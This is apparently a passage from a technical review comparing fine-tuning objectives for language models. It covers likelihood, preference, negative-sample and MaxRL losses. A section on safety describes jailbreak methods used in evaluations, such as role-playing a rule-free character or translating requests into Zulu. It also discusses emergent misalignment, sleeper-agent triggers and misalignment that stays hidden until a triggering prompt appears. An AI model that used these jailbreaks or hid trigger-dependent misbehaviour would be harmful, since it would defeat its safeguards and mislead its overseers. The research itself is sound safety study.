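Likelihood training on the chosen answers raised the win rate well above 50% at every size. DPO did slightly better at two sizes and much worse at the other two. Its score of 16.3% at the smallest size means it damaged that model, so that result probably reflects a failed configuration more than a general weakness of preference losses. Neither objective was consistently better at preserving general ability.

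The ranking can also depend on when training stops. On the 360-million-parameter model, DPO led after one epoch at 71.8% but fell to 53.2% by the fifth, while likelihood training ended at 65 to 67%. The MMPO runs with different $\beta$ values all had the same gradient, so the spread in their results gives a rough measure of noise. On the 1-billion-parameter model, these runs ended between 51% and 54%.

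Removing the second term of MMPO leaves a loss that mainly raises whichever answer the model already assigns the higher probability. The preference label changes the difference between the two scores by at most 1, which is small for answers of ordinary length. The 360-million-parameter model's win rate still rose slightly, but its peak general accuracy fell. Both answers in these pairs usually came from much larger models, so a small model could probably learn from either. Much of the gain in win rate may therefore come from the quality of the answers, and little from the labels.

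### One dataset per sweep

A sweep on one dataset can't show whether the best weight would be the same on another. With BART, Liu and colleagues' best mixture added 3.5 points of ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail, where they ran their sweep, but only 2.0 on New York Times articles. Cho and colleagues found that adding likelihood to DPO caused small changes in opposite directions on their two datasets. That could be an interaction between objective and data, but the drop on GSM8K amounts to about seven of 1,319 problems, and they used different tests for the two datasets.

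Within each dataset, the result also depends on what is wrong with the rejected answers. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) shows this by keeping DPO fixed and varying the rejected answers in five steps. The models acted as counsellors in motivational interviewing, a method that helps clients find their own reasons to change. The rejected answers ranged from giving in to a client's resistance to confronting it.

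Across the five steps, the models' score for persistence with the goal of the conversation fell from 0.518 to 0.400. Their score for attunement to the client dipped slightly and then rose from 0.528 to 0.607. The three middle points come from single runs, but the endpoints use several seeds. An experimenter who swept $\tau$ with only the confrontational answers might have concluded that preference training makes counsellors less persistent. With rejected answers that gave in to the client, the same sweep could have shown a much smaller drop in persistence.

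## Sweeps on the model's own answers

The sweeps so far used answers collected in advance. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the data is on-policy because the model being trained samples a group of answers to each problem. An automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong. The update then raises the probability of the right answers, lowers that of the wrong ones, or does both in some proportion. Raising only the probability of the right answers is success conditioning on fresh samples. The wrong answers provide the contrast that rejected answers provide in a preference loss.

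### Successes alone and failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two halves of this signal. For one problem $x$, their losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}} = -\sum_{y\ \text{right}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}} = \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

PSR and NSR stand for positive and negative sample reinforcement. W-REINFORCE combines their losses as $\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}}$. At $\lambda = 1$ it is REINFORCE, the basic algorithm for raising expected reward. At $\lambda = 0.1$ each failure counts ten times as much as each success. This is equivalent to a rejected-answer weight of $\alpha = 10$ in REDI, far above the range of 0 to 1 that Xu and colleagues considered.

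Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, with eight samples per problem. They then sampled 256 answers to each test problem and computed pass@k for $k$ from 1 to 256. AIME 2025 is a harder competition with 30 problems. PPO and GRPO are widely used reinforcement learning algorithms that train on both successes and failures.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@8 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 |
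|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| W-REINFORCE, λ = 0.1 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training on successes raised pass@1 on MATH by 10.9 points but lowered pass@256 by 5.7. The untrained model was already ahead at four attempts per problem. Training on failures raised pass@1 slightly more, although no update directly increased the probability of a right answer, and it left pass@256 unchanged. W-REINFORCE matched PPO's pass@1 and had the best or joint best MATH score at every $k$ up to 64.

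The only mixture in this comparison is $\lambda = 0.1$, so it is a good setting but not necessarily the best one. PPO and GRPO are used in place of $\lambda = 1$, but they also differ from W-REINFORCE in other ways, such as a KL penalty. On AIME, W-REINFORCE beats training on failures alone by a single problem at pass@256.

The second model, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length in a "thinking" mode, which Zhu and colleagues turned off. Training on failures alone raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores with thinking on. GRPO reached 93.9%, but training on successes alone did not improve the score. The model evidently had the ability already, and reinforcing the answers it was already likely to give did not elicit it.

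Zhu and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the probability goes. Raising one answer takes probability from every alternative, including any that are also right, while lowering a wrong answer gives probability back to the alternatives. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, lowering the second answer changes the three scores in the proportions +0.2, −0.9 and +0.7, so the alternatives' scores rise in proportion to the probability they already have. During training, the successes-only model's entropy fell quickly, while the failures-only model's stayed near its starting level.

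However, performance declined noticeably when training on failures alone continued for hundreds of updates. This did not happen with W-REINFORCE.

### Two losses with the same gradient

There is a puzzle in these results. Let $p$ be the model's probability of solving the problem. The right answers have total probability $p$ and the wrong ones $1-p$, so

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}} = -p, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}} = 1 - p$$

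The two losses differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient, and changing $\lambda$ only rescales that gradient. The different pass@k curves must therefore come from how training estimates and applies the gradient.

Sampling noise alone could produce some of the difference. Suppose a problem has two right answers, each with probability 0.5, and the model never gets it wrong. Eight samples might contain the first answer five times and the second three times. Training on successes then makes the first answer more likely. The expected change is zero whatever the current probabilities are, so nothing pulls them back to 0.5, and over many updates the model can drift towards giving only one of the answers. Training on failures makes no update on this problem.

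The usual implementations also differ from the exact gradient. Zhu and colleagues made four updates on each batch of samples, so the later updates used answers from a slightly older version of the model. They clipped the updates, which limits how far a token's probability can move, and averaged the loss over the tokens of each answer.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) removed most of these departures by using strictly on-policy updates and no length averaging. On science problems, training on only successes or only failures each gave pass@1 similar to standard GRPO, with either 8 or 1,024 training problems. The paper suggests that clipping may have influenced the earlier result. But the two studies hardly conflict, since Zhu and colleagues also found only a small gap in pass@1, and their main finding was about large $k$.

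### Other models and open-ended questions

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the separation on three models and compared the results with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO.

- On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, either half of the signal improved the training reward, but less than both together. Failures alone only matched DAPO at pass@32.
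- On Qwen3-8B-Base, training on successes taught the model to guess answers without working them out, and training on failures led to garbled text.
- On a Qwen model already fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, either half alone damaged performance.

The benefit of training on failures alone therefore depends on the starting model. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer helps only if that probability moves to better answers, which is more likely in a model with extensive mathematical pretraining. Tang and colleagues also made about 16 updates per batch of samples, compared with four in the original study, so stale samples may have added to the damage.

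Mixtures that give failures more weight held up better. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Tang and colleagues multiplied the weight of either successes or failures by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 and found that the ratio between the two weights mattered more than their absolute size. Giving successes half the weight of failures worked best on validation problems. W-REINFORCE beat DAPO on all three models, by 0.8 to 1.2 points averaged over five benchmarks, though each method's checkpoint was chosen by its score on those same benchmarks.

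The most detailed sweep, in *EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with no single right answer, using a graded reward and groups of four samples per question. An answer counted as a success if its reward was at least its group's average. The table shows the mean of four scores on two Chinese datasets, RJUA (urology) and CMD (general medical dialogue). The scores measure word overlap and semantic similarity with a reference answer, for one sample and for the best of eight.

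| Weight of successes to failures | RJUA | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 0.635 | 0.457 |
| 5 to 1 | 0.649 | 0.490 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.648 | 0.508 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.672 | 0.508 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.661 | 0.518 |
| 1 to 20 | 0.627 | 0.517 |
| Failures only | 0.662 | 0.521 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude from RJUA that failures should have about five times the weight of successes. The data support giving failures more weight, but they are weaker evidence for that exact ratio. The score drops at 1 to 20 and recovers with failures only, which looks like noise, and a separate GRPO result with equal weights is 0.655 instead of 0.648. Using only failures gave the best score on CMD. With another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it gave the worst score on RJUA, 0.614, while a ratio of 1 to 10 reached 0.668.

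The ranking also depends on the measure. When a language model judged quality on CMD, training on successes scored 0.783, GRPO 0.649 and training on failures 0.544. The averages in the table do not include this judgement, and a developer who included it could reasonably choose a different ratio.

The best ratios of 1 to 2 and 1 to 5 can't be compared directly with the 1 to 10 of W-REINFORCE. GRPO-style methods first normalise the rewards within each group. Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, give the resulting weights for right and wrong answers:

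$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of right answers in the group. With one right answer out of eight, the weights are +2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each of the seven failures, so the total weight on failures equals the weight on the success in size. A penalty applied to failures before this step largely cancels. Weights applied afterwards, as in the sweeps of Tang and Zeng, set the ratio of the two totals.

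W-REINFORCE uses the raw rewards, so the balance between successes and failures depends on the model's success rate $p$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total weight of successes is 0.3 times that of failures when $p = 0.75$, and 0.9 times when $p = 0.9$. A fixed $\lambda$ therefore favours failures heavily at first and much less once the model solves most problems.

### From expected reward to the likelihood of success

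The mixtures above change how successes and failures count within a problem. Another family of losses changes how much each problem counts. It ranges from expected reward to the likelihood of success. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows $\nabla_\theta\, p$, the gradient of the success probability. Maximum likelihood follows the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla_\theta\, p / p$, so a problem the model solves one time in ten gets ten times the weight it has in ordinary reinforcement learning.

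*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two with a series:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ independent attempts all fail. The paper's method, MaxRL, keeps only the first $T$ terms. Differentiating them gives a geometric series:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} (1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p = \frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

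The fraction is the weight on each problem. At $T = 1$ the weight is 1 for every problem, which gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and as $T$ grows it approaches $1/p$. GRPO's normalisation weights each problem by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

| Success probability | T = 1 | T = 10 | Likelihood | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 9.6 | 100 | 10.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6.5 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
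| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

GRPO also favours hard problems, but unlike the other objectives it puts extra weight on problems that the model already solves almost every time.

MaxRL is a small change to REINFORCE. Suppose the model samples $N$ answers and $K$ are right. Both methods add up the gradients of the right answers' log-probabilities, but REINFORCE divides the sum by $N$ and MaxRL divides it by $K$. When at least one answer is right, the expected value of MaxRL's average is $\nabla_\theta \log p$. The probability of getting at least one right answer is $1-(1-p)^N$, and multiplying the two gives the formula above with $T = N$. Drawing more samples therefore changes the objective as well as reducing noise.

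Unlike in SFT, "likelihood" here means the total probability of all correct answers, so the model can put its probability on any of them. The other endpoint is expected reward, which is not a preference loss. For a single problem, the expected gradient has the same direction at every setting of $T$, so this family tests how much weight training should give to easy and hard problems.

### What MaxRL changed in practice

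The MaxRL paper first used image classification, where exact likelihood training is possible. On ImageNet, MaxRL with enough samples closely followed ordinary cross-entropy training. REINFORCE made little progress from a low initial success rate, even with many samples per image.

The next test used a small transformer trained on a million different mazes, with between 4 and 128 samples per maze. MaxRL with 4 samples beat 128-sample RLOO, a version of REINFORCE with a better baseline. With 16 samples, MaxRL also beat GRPO with 128.

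A 360-million-parameter model was trained on the same GSM8K problems for up to 50 epochs. RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs, while their pass@k fell heavily. MaxRL's pass@1 improved more slowly but overtook theirs at about 30 epochs and finished higher, and its pass@k fell much less.

The largest runs trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using 16 samples per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's pass@1 on four benchmarks. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the starting model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect checker to pick out right answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same coverage.

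Comparing MaxRL with RLOO at the same number of samples tests the weighting fairly directly, and more directly than a sweep over the number of samples, which changes the objective, the amount of data and the noise together. MaxRL's larger weights on hard problems also make the gradient larger. The maze runs kept the other hyperparameters fixed, so part of MaxRL's improvement over RLOO could come from larger effective steps.

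### The best point between reward and likelihood

Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, separates the weighting from the number of samples. The weight on a problem is $p^{-\gamma}$, so $\gamma = 0$ gives expected reward, $\gamma = 1$ gives likelihood, and larger values favour hard problems even more. For a finite number of samples, Zheng derives an unbiased gradient estimator for a truncated version of this weight, which multiplies the average gradient of the successes by a factor that depends on the number of successes, $K$. With 16 samples and one success, this factor is 1/16 at $\gamma = 0$, 1 at $\gamma = 1$ and 8.5 at $\gamma = 2$. A single lucky answer can therefore dominate an update when $\gamma$ is large.

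Zheng argues that the best $\gamma$ depends on the evaluation metric, on how easily training can change each problem's success rate, and on the noise, so likelihood is not inherently the best choice. To compare values of $\gamma$ fairly, Zheng gives every update the same length. For two equally trainable problems with success rates of 0.1 and 0.5, moving from $\gamma = 0$ to $\gamma = 1$ reduces the immediate gain in pass@1 by 17% but increases the gain in pass@8 by 37%.

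This calculation covers one step and treats the problems as independent. It can't explain why MaxRL eventually overtook the other methods on pass@1 in the GSM8K runs, where early progress on hard problems may have helped later. Zheng uses theory and stylised curves to support the argument, with no training runs.

Experiments on nearly the same path do favour an intermediate value in one situation. Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, use the weight $p^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 (they call it $q$). Here $p$ is the probability that the model reaches a labelled answer after reasoning freely. Under small steps, it grows at the rate

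$$\dot p = p^{2-\gamma}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log p\|^2$$

If the last factor stays at 1, raising $p$ from 0.001 to 0.5 takes 998 units of time at $\gamma = 0$, 60 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 6 at $\gamma = 1$. These times fit their finding that high enough values of $\gamma$ let models start learning on three question-answering benchmarks where GRPO failed entirely.

But a wrong label also starts with a low probability, so the same weight makes the model memorise it faster. When Lin and Ie corrupted 20% of the labels in FinQA, a set of financial questions, scores fell by 6 to 7 points with training at $\gamma = 1$ and by less than one point at $\gamma = 0.75$. The harm from moving towards likelihood thus depends on the quality of the data. MaxRL's experiments would not have revealed this because they used checkers or reliable labels.

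### How the objective affects diversity

MaxRL's basic estimator uses only successes, yet models trained with MaxRL usually kept or improved their pass@k. It is therefore too simple to conclude from Zhu and colleagues that learning from successes destroys diversity and learning from failures preserves it.

The practical version of MaxRL subtracts the average gradient over all samples to reduce noise. Each right answer then has a weight of $1/K - 1/N$ and each wrong one $-1/N$, so wrong answers also affect the update. When every answer in a group is right, all the weights are zero. Successes-only training, even then, continues to raise the probability of whichever right answers it samples. Much of its loss of diversity may therefore come from further training on problems the model has already solved. The MaxRL paper raises a similar possibility for GRPO, because GRPO puts a large weight on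 very easy problems.

Disagreement among labels can also lower diversity. When labels split 70% to 30% between two answers, likelihood training reproduces that split, as in the earlier voting example. Lin and Ie's ideal solution instead raises the more common answer's probability to 0.845 at $\gamma = 0.5$, and toward 1 as $\gamma$ approaches zero.

Pass@k measures only part of diversity. It rises when the model solves new problems, even if it solves each in only one way, and it can't detect a loss of variety among correct answers. High entropy doesn't guarantee useful variety either, as the garbled text from Qwen3-8B-Base shows.

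### Why the data can't stay fixed

Two runs with different weights can start from the same model and first batch, but after one update their models differ, and so do their next samples. In Zhu and colleagues' runs, successes-only training soon produced batches with more right answers and more fully solved problems than failures-only training did. Training with MaxRL produced at least one right answer to more of the training problems than training with GRPO did, so the MaxRL model had more problems to learn from.

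Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, describe each MaxRL update as likelihood training on the current model's own successful answers. The loss keeps the same form, but its target distribution changes with every update. REINFORCE has the same target as MaxRL for each problem but gives more weight to problems with a higher success rate. In the earlier notation, a sweep on the model's own answers measures $M(L, D(L))$, where the dataset $D$ depends on the loss $L$. The difference between two runs therefore combines the direct effect of the objective with the effect of the data generated under it.

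An experimenter could separate these effects by freezing one model as the source of answers and training several others on its samples. Song and colleagues' framework permits this. But the samples would not come from the models being trained, and the equality between the gradients of successes and failures would no longer hold.

When a model trains on fresh samples, a wrong answer drops out of the data once the model stops producing it. A fixed dataset keeps that answer, so training can go on lowering its probability indefinitely. This may be why REDI collapsed at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ with successes and failures weighted equally, while W-REINFORCE remained stable at the same rate with each failure weighted ten times as heavily as each success.

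## Changing only the objective: effects on safety

Training on harmless data can make a model less safe. After fine-tuning on maths problems, a chat model may comply with harmful requests that it used to refuse, even though the training data contained no such requests. In the six-objective comparison mentioned earlier, Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether the choice of objective affects how much less safe the model becomes.

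### Six objectives on harmless tasks

They used five chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets: GSM8K, engineering questions, legal questions and cybersecurity questions. Each run stopped after a fixed number of tokens, up to 800,000. The objectives were SFT, DPO, ORPO and three variants of likelihood training:

- KL regularisation adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model.
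- Conditional fine-tuning puts a marker such as "safe" or "unsafe" in front of each prompt, in training and in use.
- Inoculation prompting, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Inoculation Prompting*, explicitly asks for a bad behaviour in some training prompts, so that the model links the behaviour to the request and does not learn it as a general habit.

To measure safety, Vennemeyer and colleagues took harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and rewrote them with five jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. One has the model play a character without rules, and another has it translate the request into Zulu first. A classifier labeled each attack as successful or not. The table gives the average success rate of attacks against Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, over all attacks and training budgets.

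| Objective | GSM8K | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| KL regularisation | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |

These averages include the smallest budgets, where the objectives barely differed, so they understate how much the objectives differed at larger budgets. At 25,000 tokens, results depended mainly on which of the five models was used. By 400,000 tokens, they had begun to group by objective.

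Results were similar on personality tests, which measured the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy by how often a model chose the answer typical of each trait. On GSM8K, the scores rose clearly only at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. SFT raised them most, DPO and inoculation prompting also raised them clearly, and ORPO and KL regularisation produced no statistically significant rise. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed mostly stable.

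### A mixture that did better than either part

On GSM8K, ORPO's attack rate was 6.8%, lower than both SFT's 8.5% and DPO's 9.1%. This is surprising because ORPO mixes a likelihood loss with a preference loss, so one might expect its rate to fall between the other two.

The mixture was also very close to likelihood. The preference term has a weight of 0.05 in the appendix, so $\tau = 0.05/1.05$, or about 0.05. For the pair of 100-token answers used earlier, ORPO would push the rejected answer down only 3 to 5% as hard as it pushes the chosen answer up. With the paper's formula, which compares log-probabilities instead of odds, this figure would stay below 5% for every pair. If the result is real, a very small preference share is enough to change how a model responds to jailbreaks.

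But the evidence for ORPO's advantage is thin. If the averages are treated as independent, the advantage is 1.7 ± 1.6 points over SFT and 2.3 ± 1.6 points over DPO. Six objectives allow fifteen comparisons, so a difference whose interval barely excludes zero could easily arise by chance. On the other three datasets, the intervals of all six objectives overlap, and ORPO did not have the lowest average on any of them.

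ORPO also learned the task less well. At 800,000 tokens, it reached 60.0% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting, and its attack rate was only slightly lower, at 8.7% compared with 9.3%. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that ORPO needs a larger budget to recover its accuracy, but 800,000 tokens was the largest they tested.

A model that has learned less from the new data may also have lost less of its earlier safety training, so comparing the objectives at equal accuracy would be fairer. If the token budget includes rejected answers, which the paper does not specify, ORPO was also trained on fewer maths solutions than SFT. That could explain its lower accuracy and part of its lower attack rate. But DPO would have had the same disadvantage, and its attack rate still rose steeply.

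### Which comparisons held the data fixed

The data differed between methods in several ways. Only DPO and ORPO received unsafe answers, as rejected examples. Inoculation prompting changed half of the training prompts, and conditional fine-tuning added its markers.

The appendices give the batch size, learning rate, adapter settings, and the weights for ORPO and KL regularisation, but not DPO's $\beta$. They also leave out where the unsafe answers came from and what an unsafe answer to a school maths problem looks like. If some pairs contained harmful requests with refusals as the chosen answers, the model trained with ORPO was receiving ordinary safety training alongside the maths.

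Comparing SFT with KL regularisation, and DPO with ORPO, avoids the problem because the two methods in each pair used the same answers. The table shows the change in attack rate within each pair, in percentage points.

| Change of objective | GSM8K | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT to KL regularisation | +3.0 | −0.9 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| DPO to ORPO | −2.3 | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

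Only the two GSM8K differences are larger than their uncertainty. The change from DPO to ORPO is the study's best evidence for an effect of the objective, since it suggests that a likelihood term makes preference training safer on the same pairs. The other clean comparison, between SFT and KL regularisation, contradicts the summary's claim that KL regularisation substantially reduces vulnerability. On GSM8K, KL regularisation had the highest average attack rate of the six objectives, and its interval lies entirely above that of SFT.

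The weight on the KL penalty was only 0.001, which may be too small to affect training much. If so, the KL runs were almost repeats of the SFT runs, and the 3.0-point gap between them is mostly noise. ORPO's smaller advantage could then be noise as well. It would also be hard to explain why SFT changed the personality scores while KL regularisation did not.

The summary is also too favourable to inoculation prompting. Vennemeyer and colleagues recommend it as a practical default because they say it consistently reduces vulnerability, but its average attack rate was higher than SFT's on two of the four datasets.

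Differences of this size can arise without any change of objective. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model on the same harmless data with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. Rates near 10% have less room to vary, but Vennemeyer and colleagues report no repeated runs with different seeds, so their intervals may not account for this source of error.

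Training settings can matter more than the objective. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, kept the likelihood loss and the harmless dataset fixed and changed settings such as the learning rate and batch size. The attack rate fell from 16.0% to 4.6%, a larger difference than any between objectives in the first table. Small batches and high learning rates harmed safety most. Vennemeyer and colleagues used the same settings for every objective, but their batch size of 2 may have been unusually harmful to safety.

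Replacing the rejected answers with wrong solutions to the maths problems would again be a useful control. If ORPO still lowered the attack rate, the unsafe answers could not be the cause of the drop. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* that the labels matter a great deal. When unsafe answers replaced the chosen ones, ORPO made models less safe than did any of the five other methods they tested.

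### Adding a small preference term to harmful training

A second experiment used training data that were harmful from the start. Models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, sometimes also behave badly in unrelated conversations. This is called emergent misalignment. Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, tried to prevent it by adding a DPO term with weight 0.1 to the likelihood loss, which corresponds to $\tau = 0.09$.

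The likelihood term used the harmful code, and the preference term used pairs of answers. To make the pairs, the model answered questions, and a frozen copy of it judged whether each answer complied with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Each answer that failed became the rejected answer, with a newly generated ethical answer as the chosen one. Three other wordings of the ethical test gave nearly the same results.

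Kolář trained Qwen3-4B on a harmful coding task, five times with ordinary training and five times with an added preference term. A larger model then scored its answers to 24 harmless questions, each asked 100 times, for alignment on a scale up to 100. The average was 85 ± 2.1 after ordinary training and 91 ± 0.7 with the preference term. Both versions learned the coding task about equally well, so the preference term did not raise the score by stopping the model from learning the task. Adding the term made training take about 3% longer.

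Emergent misalignment usually affects only a minority of answers, so a difference of six points can be meaningful. If normal answers score 91 and misaligned ones score 10, an average of 85 means that about 7% of the answers are misaligned. Two other methods helped besides the preference term. Steering the model's internal activations gave 90 ± 0.8, and inoculation prompting gave 88 ± 0.2.

Kolář does not state whether the questions used to create the pairs differed from the 24 test questions. If they were the same, the preference term trained the model directly on the test.

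### The loss or the bad examples

Kolář calls the negative examples critical because attempts to steer the model without them, using a likelihood loss alone, failed. But the paper gives no scores for these attempts and does not describe the good examples they used. The main comparison can't isolate the effect of the negative examples either, because the preference term introduced them together with new questions, good answers and a new loss.

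Likelihood training on good examples has succeeded elsewhere. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples from four areas and mixed in good answers to ordinary requests, equal to 5% of the harmful data. They also tested a KL penalty without added data. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to 24 general questions, each from a single run.

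| Training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples only | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
| Plus 5% good answers, chosen at random | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Plus 5% good answers, selected | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Harmful examples only, with a KL penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The selected good answers reduced misalignment by 94% on average, and the random ones by 87%. So a likelihood loss can prevent most emergent misalignment on this test without any rejected answers. The selection did use some information about bad behaviour, since it favoured answers that were much less probable under already misaligned models than under an aligned one. But the random answers were chosen without that information, and they still achieved most of the reduction.

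Kolář's likelihood runs may have failed because of their good examples, their weighting or the smaller model. A direct test would use the same questions and ethical answers in two runs, one with DPO and one with likelihood on the ethical answers alone. The source of the answers may matter too. The model wrote both answers in Kolář's pairs, and Fraser and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers to harmless questions harmed its safety far less than training it on human-written ones.

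The last row of the table tests the objective alone, because the KL penalty added no data. In this test, the penalty reduced misalignment by about 91%, with a weight 100 times as large as in Vennemeyer and colleagues' experiments. It also prevented models from learning some harmless tasks. When Kaczér and colleagues redefined the arithmetic operators, ordinary training reached 30 to 38% accuracy, while training with the penalty never exceeded 1%.

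All of these reductions depend on the test questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o by likelihood on mixtures of insecure code and good chat answers. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary prompts were misaligned. The figure rose to 25% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the harmful training data, so the good examples had hidden much of the misalignment without removing it.

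Kolář's preference term could have the same weakness, since it can only lower the probability of bad answers that the model gives during training. Kolář also tried the method on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave only after a particular trigger. The self-check found nothing to correct until the trigger was present.

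## Varying objective and data independently

A crossed design can separate the effects that Kolář's preference term combined. Few experiments cross objective and data completely, but several come close. Their results differ depending on whether they measure forgetting, the values a model expresses or learning from weak examples.

### Forgetting and the source of the answers

The four-way comparison in *RL's Razor* is close to a full crossing of objective and data. The model was Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, and the new task was a set of chemistry questions.

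| Source of answers | Without negative examples | With negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set from other models | SFT | SimPO |
| Fresh samples from the model in training | Success-only REINFORCE | GRPO |

Success-only REINFORCE is success conditioning on fresh samples, so it has the same loss as SFT. The main difference is the source of the answers, which for SFT is GPT-4o.

With any of these methods, a model can forget less because it learned less. To allow for this, the researchers trained many models under different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between chemistry accuracy and scores on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding. Success-only REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT.

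The better retention with fresh samples was therefore a data effect. (Negatives can still matter for other properties, such as pass@k.)

The evidence about negatives is weaker than the evidence about the source. The paper's SimPO loss uses summed log-probabilities, with no length normalisation and no $\beta$, so a pair loses 99% of its weight once the chosen answer leads by about 5.6 in total log-probability. In a long answer, that is a tiny lead per token, so many rejected answers may have had little influence. The rejected answers also came from another model, so the experiment did not test a fixed set of the model's own mistakes.

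### Distance from the starting model

*RL's Razor* explains the result by how far each method moves the model, measured as the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi_\theta$, averaged over prompts from the new task. This measurement requires no data from the old tasks.

The researchers tested this measure on a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further on a task where any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all right answers for a picture of a 4. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. Across about 500 models and checkpoints per method, a single quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in the network's weights explained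 at most 58%. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

If distance determines forgetting, likelihood training should also forget little when its labels are close to what the model already does. For the digit task, the researchers computed labels that were always correct and as close as possible to the network's starting probabilities. SFT on these labels retained more than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off. Both tests kept the likelihood loss and used better data, and the loss's disadvantage disappeared.

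A constructed example shows why a model's own samples keep it close to its starting point. Suppose it gives two right answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, with the other 0.4 on wrong answers. Keeping only the right samples gives 0.83 and 0.17. The divergence of this distribution from the starting one is $\log(1/0.6) = 0.51$, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. A teacher that always writes the second answer is just as accurate, but the divergence is $\log 10 = 2.30$. (This calculation, like the paper's theorem, puts the trained model first in the KL divergence. In the digit experiment, that direction predicted forgetting almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation.)

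### An independent test and a puzzle

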